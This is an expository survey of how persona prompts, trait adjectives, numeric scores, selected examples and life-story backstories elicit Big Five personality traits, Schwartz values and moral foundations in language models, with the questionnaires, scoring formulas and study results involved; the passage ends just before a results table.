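# Eliciting human-like personality and values in language models through prompts and self-reflection

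## Personality, values and how a prompt can set them

Large language models learn to continue text from the writing of a great many people, so the same model can answer a question like a worrier or like a traditionalist, depending on the text that comes before it. Getting a model to express a chosen trait is called trait elicitation. In-context methods of trait elicitation change only the model's input and not its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. They usually use a persona prompt, which is text placed before the task that describes the kind of person the target model should act as. Developers want such methods to tailor assistants to individual users, and social scientists want them to simulate people in surveys and experiments.

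*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) tested whether a persona prompt changes how nine models respond to an everyday situation. Each model had to describe how it would react if a friend took much longer than usual to answer an email. The prompt began either with "You are an assistant" or with a paragraph portraying a highly neurotic person. GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, two of the nine models, then rated every reply from 1 (strongly at odds with neuroticism) to 5 (strongly in line with it). With the persona, the rating of GPT-4's reply rose from 1.5 to 5.0. All nine models scored 3.0 or below without the persona, and eight reached 5.0 with it, while ChatGPT reached 3.5. GPT-4 rated its own replies as well as the other models', but the text of the replies leaves little doubt about the effect. In one neurotic reply, the model wrote that the silence would "easily trigger anxiety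 and worry" and imagined mostly bad reasons for it.

These models are old now, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) measured five open models without a persona, and their neuroticism scores were between 1.0 and 2.6 out of 5. Models are calm by default, but a persona easily changes that. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model with a neurotic persona about telling a friend of a dent in his new car. It began with worst-case scenarios and predicted, "I'll probably stutter and stumble over my words".

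### Three ways of describing a person

Neuroticism is one of the Big Five traits, the most widely used description of personality. Psychologists identified these traits through factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds which questions people tend to answer alike. The table combines the adjectives in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* with the short definitions in *MASC* (2026), which uses a model to judge the personality of counselling clients from their conversations.

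| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, drawn to new things | dislikes change, resists new ideas |
| Conscientiousness | organised, reliable, thorough | messy, puts things off |
| Extraversion | outgoing, talkative, starts conversations | prefers solitude, finds company tiring |
| Agreeableness | kind, forgiving, sympathetic | takes little interest in others or their problems |
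| Neuroticism | anxious, tense, easily upset | emotionally stable, copes well with stress |

Personality in this sense covers how someone tends to act and feel. Values concern what a person is after. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten of them, and he arranged them in a circle. In the order of that circle they are:

- Universalism: understanding and protecting all people, and nature.
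- Benevolence: the welfare of the people one is close to.
- Conformity: restraint from acts that would upset others or break social norms.
- Tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion.
- Security: safety and stability, for oneself and for society.
- Power: status, and control over people and resources.
- Achievement: personal success by the standards of one's society.
- Hedonism: pleasure for oneself.
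- Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge.
- Self-direction: independent thought and action. The circle closes here, next to universalism.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) explains that the order matters because neighbours on the circle have compatible goals, while values on opposite sides conflict. A person can pursue tradition and security with the same decision, but it is much harder to seek dominance over people and treat them all as equals. Two broad oppositions summarise the circle. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, tradition and conformity). Hedonism sits where openness to change meets self-enhancement. A persona prompt for one value should therefore change the others in a way that fits the circle.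 For example, a model told to prize power should care less about universalism than it did before. The prompt's effect has to be judged on the whole value profile, meaning the scores on all ten values.

Moral Foundations Theory is narrower. It deals with the concerns that people bring to judgements of right and wrong, and it traces them to human evolution. The version in use here has five foundations:

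- Care: protecting others from suffering.
- Fairness: justice, reciprocity and no cheating.
- Loyalty: standing by one's own group.
- Authority: respect for legitimate rank and order.
- Sanctity: keeping the body and sacred things from degradation.

*IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2025) covers all three systems with a method in which a model writes and refines a first-person self-reflection for each trait.

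### Questionnaires and how to score them

Each system has questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements, and respondents mark their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Its successor, the BFI-2, has 60 statements and divides each trait into three narrower facets. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values by describing fictional people, and respondents rate how much each one resembles them on a six-point scale. It has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, the longest being the PVQ-RR. In the older Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents directly rate how important each value on a list is as a guiding principle in their lives. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), they indicate which considerations matter when judging an act and how far they agree with a set of moral statements. Its revision, the MFQ-2, splits fairness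 into equality and proportionality.

Researchers give a model the same items, usually with an instruction to reply with a number only. The answers are the model's self-report.

A trait score is normally the average of the answers to that trait's items, after reversing the items that describe the opposite of the trait. For example, the BFI measures neuroticism partly with the statement "Remains calm in tense situations", which an anxious person ought to disagree with. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so an answer of 2 ("a little disagree") contributes 4, a fairly high neuroticism score. On a scale from 1 to 6, the scorer subtracts the answer from 7. Which items need reversing depends on which end of the trait the scale is named after. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) uses a 50-item list that measures emotional stability,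 the opposite of neuroticism, so the reversed items include "I get stressed out easily".

Reverse-keyed items expose respondents who agree with everything, which makes them useful for testing language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* reports that the small model Llama3-8b scored 3.00 for neuroticism without a persona and 3.50 after a prompt made of neurotic adjectives. The score very probably rose because the model agreed with every item, both that it worries and that it stays calm. Three of the BFI's eight neuroticism items are reverse-keyed, so answering "strongly agree" to all eight gives five scores of 5 and three of 1, with an average of 3.50 and a standard deviation of 1.94. The study reports exactly that standard deviation for Llama3-8b with the prompt. Without a persona, the standard deviation was zero, so the model had answered "neither agree nor disagree"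 to all eight items. GPT-4 did far better. A persona written as a full descriptive paragraph raised its score from 2.50 to 4.50, against a human average of 2.90.

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items. To correct for people who rate everything highly, Schwartz subtracts each person's average rating from their value scores, which leaves only their relative priorities.

### Why a prompt changes the answer

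A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the task prompt, for instance the question about the silent friend, and $y$ is a complete response. $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The subscript $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and the vertical bar means "given". Now put a persona prompt $e$ in front of the task. The response comes from a different distribution:

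$$p_\theta(y \mid x, e)$$

In the notation of Bai and colleagues, the weights $\theta$ are the same in both expressions, and an in-context method changes only the instruction string $e$. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), the instruction is empty in the default condition, and in one of the others it opens with "You are a person with very high Neuroticism".

Why should a string have so much leverage? Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, started from the training data. Text from the web mixes the utterances of many different personalities, while a model without a persona shows only something like their average. If the separate personalities are still in there, a suitable prompt might bring one of them out. A simple way to write the idea down is as a mixture over kinds of writer $c$:

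$$p_\theta(y \mid x, e) \approx \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, e)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The persona prompt changes how much weight each kind of writer gets, but not what each kind would say. Suppose anxious writers respond to the silent friend with a worried message 80% of the time, and calm writers do so 10% of the time. If the model treats the text so far as 10% likely to come from an anxious writer, the chance of a worried reply is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%. If the persona prompt raises that 10% to 90%, the chance of a worried reply becomes 73%.

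This is an idealisation, since nobody has found a list of writers inside a model, but it fits how some researchers administer questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; peer-reviewed version titled *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues placed a short biography and a test statement in the prompt. They then compared the probabilities of the possible ratings, such as "1" and "5", as continuations, rather than having the model write out an answer. A self-report taken this way is a reading of $p_\theta(y \mid x, e)$.

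Effects that the prompt did not specify are better evidence. Yehudai and colleagues gave models one-value personas, such as a person who "greatly values power", and had them answer yes-or-no questions about a wide range of attitudes. Personas built on conservation and self-enhancement values agreed more with conservative political statements than personas built on the opposing values, as studies of people would predict. In Qwen3-235B, the answer patterns of opposed value groups also correlated negatively. A model that only echoed its prompt would not be expected to produce either result, so the models had apparently learned which attitudes go together in people.

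The mixture picture is wrong in at least two places, one of which is how a model behaves without a persona. If such a model were just the average writer, it should score near the human average, as Jiang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. But most of the models in the 2024 comparison were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than people. A likely reason is that after a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further to give helpful and pleasant replies. A persona prompt therefore has to counteract the effects of this training as well as choose among writers.

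Prompted and unprompted values also differ somewhat inside the model. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected replies to the same user queries with an empty system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation) and with one that told the model to prioritise a particular value. For each condition, they compared the model's internal activity when a reply expressed the value with its activity when it did not. The two resulting patterns overlapped, though each had a distinct part, and adding either pattern to the model's activity made it express the value. The part specific to unprompted values made the wording more varied, while the part specific to prompted values strengthened obedience to instructions in general, even in translation and in jailbreaking, where a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules. A persona prompt therefore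 draws on tendencies the model already has and also acts as an instruction to follow, which may help explain why prompted characters tend to exaggerate their traits.

### What a trait is in a model

Serapio-García and colleagues define personality in people as characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, and call the model's version "synthetic" throughout. Bai and colleagues also distinguish their use of "trait" from the psychological one. They use it for behavioural and motivational properties that someone might want a model to have. Frising and Balcells define a model's "personality" from the user's perspective, as the set of differences that people perceive between models. In all these usages, a trait in a model is a pattern in its outputs, and describing the pattern doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. A neurotic reply about a dented car, for example, is not evidence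 that the model felt worried. Jiang and colleagues claimed that models have personality in the behavioural sense, but warned against concluding that models are human or conscious.

It is unclear whether questionnaires designed for humans suit language models at all, a question that *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tests systematically. Only behavioural experiments can show whether a model's score predicts what it does in other tasks. A person's disposition also lasts for years, whereas a prompted trait depends on the prompt and leaves no trace in the model's weights once the prompt is removed.

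A trait can also look different from one situation to another. Wei and colleagues compared which units in two small models responded to personality prompts across 30 topics of conversation. For a single trait, the responding units differed about as much between the most distant topics as between two different traits. People also vary with circumstances, but their life history ties the variations together. Frising and Balcells suspect that models have no such unifying idea of who they are. If they are right, an instruction like "Be extroverted" leaves open which of the many kinds of extravert the model will act like.

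## Describing the trait in words

A developer who wants an extraverted assistant can tell the model to be extraverted. Longer persona prompts add adjectives, a written portrait or a number for the trait's strength. How much these additions help depends on the trait and the model.

### A bare instruction

In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 prompts of the form "You are a/an X person", where X was the adjective for one of the Big Five traits. GPT-3.5 then took the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), which the researchers assembled from questionnaires for people. The main version has 120 statements, such as "You love large parties". The model rated each from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", which gave a score from 1 to 5 for each trait.

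Naming the trait worked very well for conscientiousness, which rose from 3.83 without a persona to 4.96. It failed for neuroticism, where GPT-3.5 scored 3.12 without a persona and 2.83 when told it was a neurotic person.

The instruction also changed traits that it didn't mention. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was an open person raised openness to 4.12, but it also raised conscientiousness to 4.79 and cut neuroticism to 1.67. Conscientiousness went up under all five instructions, even the one to be neurotic. Apparently, any instruction to be a certain kind of person also made GPT-3.5 answer like a fairly decent and capable person.

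### Adjectives in nine grades

Serapio-García and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) described each trait with several adjectives and varied their intensity. They took 70 adjectives in opposite pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative", which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five, and expanded the list to 104. They then added qualifiers that questionnaires use, which gave nine levels, from "extremely" with the low adjectives, through "neither ... nor" in the middle, to "extremely" with the high ones.

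The adjectives follow a short biography. At level 7 of extraversion, the prompt reads "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." At level 4, slightly below the middle, it begins "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". Some lists include traits that most users wouldn't expect. The prompt for extremely low openness also includes "extremely unintelligent" and "extremely socially conservative", and the adjectives for low agreeableness include "dishonest" and "immoral".

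Before using the adjectives, the researchers checked whether a questionnaire measures anything coherent in a language model. They created 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 biographies, which had lines like "My favorite holiday is Halloween", with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the rating scale. Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the shorter BFI, and 11 tests of related qualities.

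The first check was reliability, which means that the items for one trait produce consistent answers. A standard measure is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items for the trait, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If respondents who agree with one extraversion item tend to agree with the others, the variance of the totals is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha is close to 1. If the answers are unrelated, alpha is near 0. GPT-4o reached 0.97 on four of the traits and 0.95 on openness. Llama 2 70B, trained only on raw text, stayed below 0.1 on all five, while the version trained for chat scored between 0.81 and 0.93. Training a model to follow instructions therefore affected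 alpha far more than size did.

High reliability doesn't prove that the items measure the right thing. A model that gave the most flattering answer to every item would also look consistent. The researchers therefore tested validity in three ways:

- A trait's score on the IPIP-NEO should correlate with its score on the BFI. In GPT-4o, the average correlation was 0.90.
- That correlation should be clearly stronger than the correlations with other traits, by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed with 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo managed only 0.28, so its traits partly blurred together.
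- Traits should relate to other qualities as they do in people. For instance, agreeable respondents should report less aggression, and conscientious ones should care more about achievement. The larger models with instruction training mostly passed.

These tests compare 1,250 variations of a prompt for one model, using only questionnaires as measures. They show that a capable model's answers are consistent with one another much as people's answers are, so it is reasonable to use the questionnaire to check whether the adjectives work.

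The adjectives worked very well when the prompt set one trait at a time. Each model received 2,250 prompts, one for each combination of five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies. The measure of success was rank correlation, which equals 1 if a higher level in the prompt always goes with a higher score. For GPT-4o it was at least 0.96 on every trait. The median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, almost the whole scale. But rank correlation can be high even when the effect is small. Mistral 7B Instruct also put the levels in roughly the right order, but its scores moved by only 0.78 points on average between the two extremes.

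Setting all five traits at once was harder. Across all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low levels, the average distance between high and low scores fell from about 3.5 points to 2.5 in GPT-4o, and from 3.1 to 1.3 in Llama 2-Chat 70B. A realistic character has a level on every trait, so these lower figures better indicate what a full personality description can achieve.

### From questionnaires to written text

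Users see a chatbot's replies but not its questionnaire answers, so the traits also have to show in free text. *PersonaLLM* (2023), by Hang Jiang, Xiajie Zhang and colleagues, was an early test of this. Models with assigned Big Five personalities wrote stories, and raters then judged the stories for personality.

Serapio-García and colleagues ran a much larger test with Facebook status updates. They reused their 2,250 prompts but asked for a list of updates on work, family, friends and similar topics. Apply Magic Sauce, a separate program trained on real people's status updates, then estimated the writer's personality. The rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the program's estimate, averaged over the five traits, ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across four models. The weakest single result was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

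When prompted for extremely high neuroticism, Flan-PaLM wrote an update worrying about drowning in the bath and concluding that "Everything ends in death in the end, anyway". When prompted for extremely low neuroticism, it wrote as a 32-year-old man who lives with his parents, plays video games all night and has "not a cloud in my sky". The second character is calm, but he is also lazy, which was not part of the prompt.

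The questionnaire scores also predicted the personality in the updates, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in research on people. The comparison favors the models because the same adjectives produced both the questionnaire answers and the updates. Those adjectives also ran from one extreme to the other, whereas most people are near the middle, and correlations tend to be higher when the range is wider.

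### A portrait the model writes itself

Jiang and colleagues went beyond adjectives with Personality Prompting, or P², in which the target model writes its own persona prompt. It has three steps:

1. The researchers start from the bare instruction, for example to be extraverted.
2. They replace the label with keywords from psychological studies. The usual adjectives for extraversion are "active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative". For the low end of a trait, a model supplies antonyms.
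3. The target model turns the keywords into a few sentences about a person with the trait, and this portrait goes in front of every question.

The portrait is meant to draw on what the model has already learned about such people. The table shows GPT-3.5's MPI score for the trait each prompt was intended to raise. For the third row, an automatic search picked the three most effective adjectives.

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
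|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.50 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.58 | 3.12 |
| Bare instruction | 4.12 | 4.96 | 4.58 | 4.46 | 2.83 |
| Three adjectives | 4.08 | 5.00 | 4.54 | 4.50 | 2.75 |
| P² portrait | 4.54 | 4.92 | 4.58 | 5.00 | 3.75 |

One word was enough for conscientiousness and extraversion, and the portrait added little. The portrait helped with openness and agreeableness, and it was the only prompt that raised neuroticism. A likely reason is that a portrait describes what an anxious person does and feels, which is harder to ignore than a label.

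The exact wording of the portrait affects scores considerably. When GPT-4 rephrased the portraits five times, GPT-3.5's openness scores ranged from 3.67 to 4.25, compared with 4.54 for the original. The lowest is barely above the score without a persona. For neuroticism, all five rephrasings scored higher than the original, and the best reached 4.50. Nobody had optimised the original portraits, so there was room for later automatic searches to improve on them.

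The researchers also tested the portraits outside the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 wrote short essays about everyday scenarios, and readers decided whether each essay showed more or less of the trait than one written without a persona. Fifty people judged the P² essays. For extraversion, 90% recognised the high version and 92% the low one. In the high version, the narrator arrives at a party knowing nobody and would "take the opportunity to introduce myself to the other guests". Only 45% recognised the low version of conscientiousness, slightly worse than guessing. The scenario was a possible gas leak at the office, and in the essay that the researchers printed, the character, who is meant to be careless, looks for the source, calls for help and warns colleagues. The readers saw only one essay for each version of each trait, so these percentages reflect the particular essays more than the method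 in general.

*Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which also contains the nine-model comparison behind the silent friend example, reports a wider test. With P² portraits, the models' essays received average ratings close to 5 for all five traits. Reversed portraits lowered ratings for the traits that models normally show, such as agreeableness, to the low end of the scale. The two models that rated the essays agreed closely.

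### Putting a number on the trait

*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) states the strength of a trait as a number. Its Big5-Scaler prompt explains what a high scorer is like and then adds a line such as "Your extraversion score is 90 out of 100". A longer version does the same for 30 facets of the traits, and a third version combines the two.

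They first gave Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, the maximum score on one trait at a time. With the short prompt, it scored above 4 on every trait except neuroticism, which fell from 3.01 to 2.73. With P², it scored lower than normal on four of the five traits in the same test, although Jiang and colleagues had found increases on all five with the shorter MPI. Small models evidently respond to a portrait much less predictably than large ones.

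Cho and Cheong then raised the number in steps of ten while holding the other traits at 50, using three newer open models with 8 to 25 billion parameters. The questionnaire scores mostly rose with the number, and the correlations were usually above 0.85, but there were odd exceptions. With the short prompt, for example, LLaMA3-8B's openness score on one of the two questionnaires fell slightly as the number rose.

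The numbers were much less accurate for specifying a whole personality. Cho and Cheong gave each model 50 random profiles, with a separate score for each trait, and compared the questionnaire results with the scores in the prompt. On a 100-point scale, the typical error ranged from 21 to 33 points, depending on the model, the prompt and the size of the scale. If the random scores were spread evenly, a model that ignored the prompt and always answered in the middle would be off by about 30 points. Half of the 36 settings did no better than that. The best result came from Phi4-14B with the short prompt and scores out of 10, so a more detailed prompt and a finer scale did not improve accuracy.

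The models had even more trouble matching real people. Seventeen graduate students took a personality test, and the models received their scores and took the same test. The average error was about 1.8, close to the 2.0 that Cho and Cheong expected from random answers. Results were similarly modest when two copies of a model with different random profiles talked for 20 turns and another model judged which was higher on a trait, or whether they were equal. The judges were right between 35% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

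Human readers have trouble with the middle of the scale too. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) put a trait description and a score from 1 to 5 in the prompt and asked four models about their preferences and outlook. Eight people rated 288 of the answers, and a classifier built on GPT-4o rated the rest. When the prompt asked for a middle score, the text often came across as clearly high or low, usually in the direction the model already leaned. Nearly half of the texts for neuroticism contained no recognisable sign of the trait, but the classifier was poor at judging neuroticism and may have missed it in some of them.

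Molchanova and colleagues concluded that asking for a high or low level of a trait makes more sense than asking for a precise one. The adjective study did find nine orderly levels, but it used a questionnaire, which averages dozens of answers per trait, so even a slight tendency shows up in the score. A reader with one short text can hardly tell "a bit talkative" from "talkative". For most uses, then, wording controls a trait's direction reliably and its strength only roughly.

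### Asking for a value

Measuring values raises a different problem, because a reply can express a value that was already in the conversation. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) introduces a score that accounts for this. For each combination of 1,000 everyday dialogues and Schwartz's ten values, the model wrote the next turn with the instruction "Generate a short response that aligns with the value", followed by the value's name. The prompt didn't define the value, but a longer prompt could use Schwartz's definitions.

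A classifier checked whether the value was present in the last two turns before the reply, and again in the last turn together with the reply. Each dialogue therefore counts as a gain ($G$) if the value is new, as retained ($R$) if it was there and remains, as a loss ($L$) if it disappears, and as neutral ($N$) if it is absent both times. The score for a value $v$ is:

$$S_v = G_v + R_v - L_v - 0.5\,N_v$$

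A neutral result lowers the score less than a loss does because some values don't fit some conversations. Abbo and Belpaeme then rescaled the score so that 0 is the worst possible result for that set of dialogues and 1 is the best.

For example, the classifier found self-direction in 310 of the 1,000 dialogues at the start. With a plain request for a short response, the model added it in 175 dialogues, kept it in 192, lost it in 118 and left it absent in 515. The score is 175 + 192 − 118 − 257.5 = −8.5. The worst possible score is −655 and the best is 1,000, so the rescaled score is 0.39. When the prompt named the value, gains rose to 550, losses fell to 18, and the rescaled score rose to 0.85.

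Naming the value raised the average score across all ten values from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction, achievement and hedonism improved the most. Conformity improved the least, from 0.44 to 0.54. Universalism also gained little, but the model already scored 0.81 on it when the prompt didn't name it.

The overall improvement is large, but the differences between values are less certain. The classifier chose among three possible answers, and in a check against human labels it was right only 52% of the time about self-direction and 51% about security. The study used one model, a version of Wizard-Vicuna-13B without safety training. It scored only the value that the prompt named, so the score doesn't measure whether opposing values fell, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

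### When the prompt and the test share words

A high score in many of these studies may show only that the model matched words shared by the prompt and the test. Jiang and colleagues list "forgiving" among the adjectives for agreeableness, and the MPI includes the statement "You have a forgiving nature". Serapio-García and colleagues sorted their adjectives by the 30 facets of the IPIP-NEO, with a psychometrician adding more where a facet had too few, and then used the same test to measure the effect. The value classifier may have a similar weakness, since a reply that merely mentions tradition could be classified as expressing that value.

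Word matching can't explain everything. The instruction to be a conscientious person shares no words with the questionnaire item "Do more than what's expected of you", but it raised GPT-3.5's score almost to the top of the scale. And if GPT-3.5 had only been matching words, the instruction to be neurotic should have raised its neuroticism score instead of lowering it. But this answers only the narrowest version of the objection, because questionnaire items are close to being paraphrases of the trait. A model that understands the prompt can work out the right answers without behaving any differently elsewhere. Larger tests such as TRAIT, which has over 8,000 multiple-choice questions, depend less on single words but still have this problem.

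Free text is better evidence because the model itself has to come up with signs of the trait. The status updates for low conscientiousness describe a four-hour nap and a day of video games, neither of which is in the list of adjectives. Molchanova and colleagues asked their raters to highlight the words that revealed a trait, and only 16% of the language patterns in the texts came from the prompt. Claude 3 Haiku did sometimes copy from the prompt by stating its assigned traits outright, despite instructions not to, and the researchers had to mask or remove those passages.

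Another way to avoid the objection is to test something the prompt doesn't describe, as Yehudai and colleagues did when they asked one-value personas about politics. *From Five Dimensions to Many* did this with data from real people. Models received the Big Five answers of 816 people and predicted each person's responses to nine other psychological scales. The correlations between scales closely matched those in the human data (R² above 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). The models had therefore picked up how traits go together in people, which takes more than repeating the prompt. However, a model could match these group-level correlations while getting many individuals wrong.

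## Showing the trait through examples and life stories

The word "extraverted" doesn't specify which kind of extravert a model will imitate, and some trait words don't work at all, such as "neurotic" with GPT-3.5. Giving the model things a person has said, their past opinions or their life story narrows down the kind of person it imitates.

In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) compared naming a persona in the prompt with showing examples of it. They used Anthropic's collections of statements for 99 personas, which include agreeableness, narcissism and an interest in literature. Half of the statements for each persona fit it and half contradict it. A small chat version of Llama 2 was asked whether it would make each statement, and its score was the percentage of answers that suited the persona. Guessing would give 50%. The model scored 65.5% without any persona and only 53.9% when the prompt named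 one. It scored 74.9% when given a one-sentence description of the persona that it had written itself, and 79.7% when given three randomly chosen statements, each with its correct answer.

In the mixture picture, each example is evidence about what kind of writer produced the text. Let $c$ be a writer with the trait, $c'$ a writer without it, and $x$ the examples. Bayes' rule then gives the odds:

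$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Suppose the odds that a writer has a trait start at 1 to 99, and each example is three times as likely to come from a writer with the trait as from one without it. The probability of the trait rises to 8% after two examples, 45% after four and 88% after six. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with personas such as a narcissistic one. As examples were added, the model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A few examples may therefore seem to have no effect even when adding a few more would work.

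### Choosing the examples

PICLe, short for Persona In-Context Learning, looks for the statements that give the strongest evidence. For a persona $\phi$ and a statement $x$, Bayes' rule says:

$$p(\phi \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \phi)}{p(x)}\, p(\phi)$$

The last factor is the same for every statement, so the best statement is the one with the largest ratio. Choi and Li estimate the top of the fraction by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the persona's statements, which takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. The original model supplies the bottom. Taking logarithms gives each statement a score:

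$$\delta = \log p_{\text{persona}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The three highest-scoring statements and their answers go before every question. The original model then responds with its weights unchanged. The fine-tuned copy only helps choose the examples.

Here is how the score works for two statements about literature, with invented probabilities:

| Statement | $\log p_{\text{base}}$ | $\log p_{\text{persona}}$ | $\delta$ |
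|---|---|---|---|
| "Books are an important part of my life." | −20 | −16 | 4 |
| A longer one that begins "I enjoy discussing literature, talking about what books and poems mean" | −90 | −75 | 15 |

The short statement is much more probable under both models, because every extra word makes a text less probable. But fine-tuning made the short statement only about 55 times more likely ($e^4$), and the long one over three million times ($e^{15}$), so PICLe picks the long one. PICLe also favoured long, specific statements in the experiment, and scored 88.1%. Choosing the most probable statements under either model favoured short ones and scored about 72%. However, $\delta$ adds up over all the words in a statement, which gives long statements an advantage, so some of PICLe's success may come from putting more text about the persona in the prompt.

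A common alternative is to pick the examples most similar to the question. This scored 84.6% on Llama 2 and did slightly worse than random selection on Vicuna and GPT-J. Choi and Li don't explain why, but the formula suggests that an example can share the question's topic without being informative about the persona. If the question is about treating people kindly, the closest match may be another polite sentence that any chat assistant would agree with. Both models in the formula assign such a sentence about the same probability, so $\delta$ is near zero and the example is weak evidence.

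How the examples are chosen matters much less when they all fit the trait. In the main experiment, the selection methods had no labels showing which statements fit the persona and which contradicted it. Once Choi and Li removed the contradicting ones, random examples scored 91.5%, similar ones 92.4% and PICLe 93.1%. A developer with reliable examples can therefore skip the fine-tuning and lose very little, at least on yes-or-no questions, the only kind tested.

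### Choosing among several answers

Examples can also help choose among several responses the model has written. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024) designed such a method in *ICDPO* to make replies more helpful and less harmful. Bai and colleagues later adapted it to traits by using questionnaire answers as the examples.

The model first reads a few demonstrations $d$, which are sample questions with good answers, and then the new question $x$. Song and colleagues used two demonstrations and had the model write three candidate answers. For each answer $y$, they compared its probability with and without the demonstrations:

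$$S = \log \pi(y \mid d, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, and the method keeps the answer with the highest $S$. Suppose the demonstrations come from an anxious person and the question is about the friend who hasn't replied. The bland answer "I'd wait a bit longer" might have a log-probability of −8 with or without the demonstrations, so $S$ is 0. A detailed, worried answer might have −37 without them and −30 with them, so $S$ is 7. The method keeps the worried answer because the demonstrations made it more likely, even though the bland answer is still more probable.

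The formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the trained model than under the original. ICDPO skips the training and replaces the trained model with the original model given demonstrations.

Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. A separate model that rates replies gave Mistral 7B an average score of −11.8 without demonstrations and 63.8 with them. Choosing among three answers raised this to 68.8. Choosing added between 5 and 7 points for all three models in this comparison, none of which had more than 7 billion parameters.

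To calculate $S$, a developer has to give the model a finished answer and get the probability of each token under two prompts. Open models allow this, but many commercial services return only the text they generate, or probabilities only for the tokens they generate. For example, Song and colleagues could use GPT-3.5 to write demonstrations but couldn't obtain its probabilities for text they supplied.

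### Life stories

A few statements say little about a person's upbringing, work or family, all of which affect their opinions. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, put a whole first-person life story in the prompt. Their method, Anthology, simulates the participants of a survey in four steps:

1. A base model, meaning one without chat training, continues the prompt "Tell me about yourself." Repeating this produced about 10,000 backstories. The wording is deliberately plain, because academic language leads to more highly educated narrators.
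2. The model answers questions about age, income, education and so on as each narrator. A story may not mention these things, so the researchers ask several times and record how often each answer comes up.
3. They match the stories to the people who took the real survey. The fit between a person and a story is the product of the probabilities that the narrator shares each of the person's characteristics. If a narrator answers "65 or older" 90% of the time and "Republican" half of the time, the fit with a 70-year-old Republican is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Greedy matching gives each person the best story, even if someone else already has it. The alternative uses each story at most once and maximises the total fit.
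4. The model reads the story and the matched person's demographic details, and then takes the survey. Its earlier answers stay in the prompt.

One narrator, now over 60, grew up poor in the backwoods and sometimes went to school hungry. The day before payday, the narrator's mother would spend the child's allowance on red roses because she couldn't resist them. A list of demographic traits would leave out this detail, which suggests a good deal about the narrator's attitude to money and family.

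The method needs a base model. When Moon and colleagues asked chat models for life stories, the answers were short, vague and evasive. Given a backstory, chat models also avoided the less admirable things that real people do.

The researchers simulated three national surveys by the Pew Research Center and measured the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers. This is the average distance the answers would have to move along the response scale to make the two distributions equal. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three surveys with a smaller model and a pool of 35,000 longer backstories. The table gives the distances, where lower is better. The demographic prompt is a short biography or a list of questions and answers, whichever did better. The backstory results use greedy matching.

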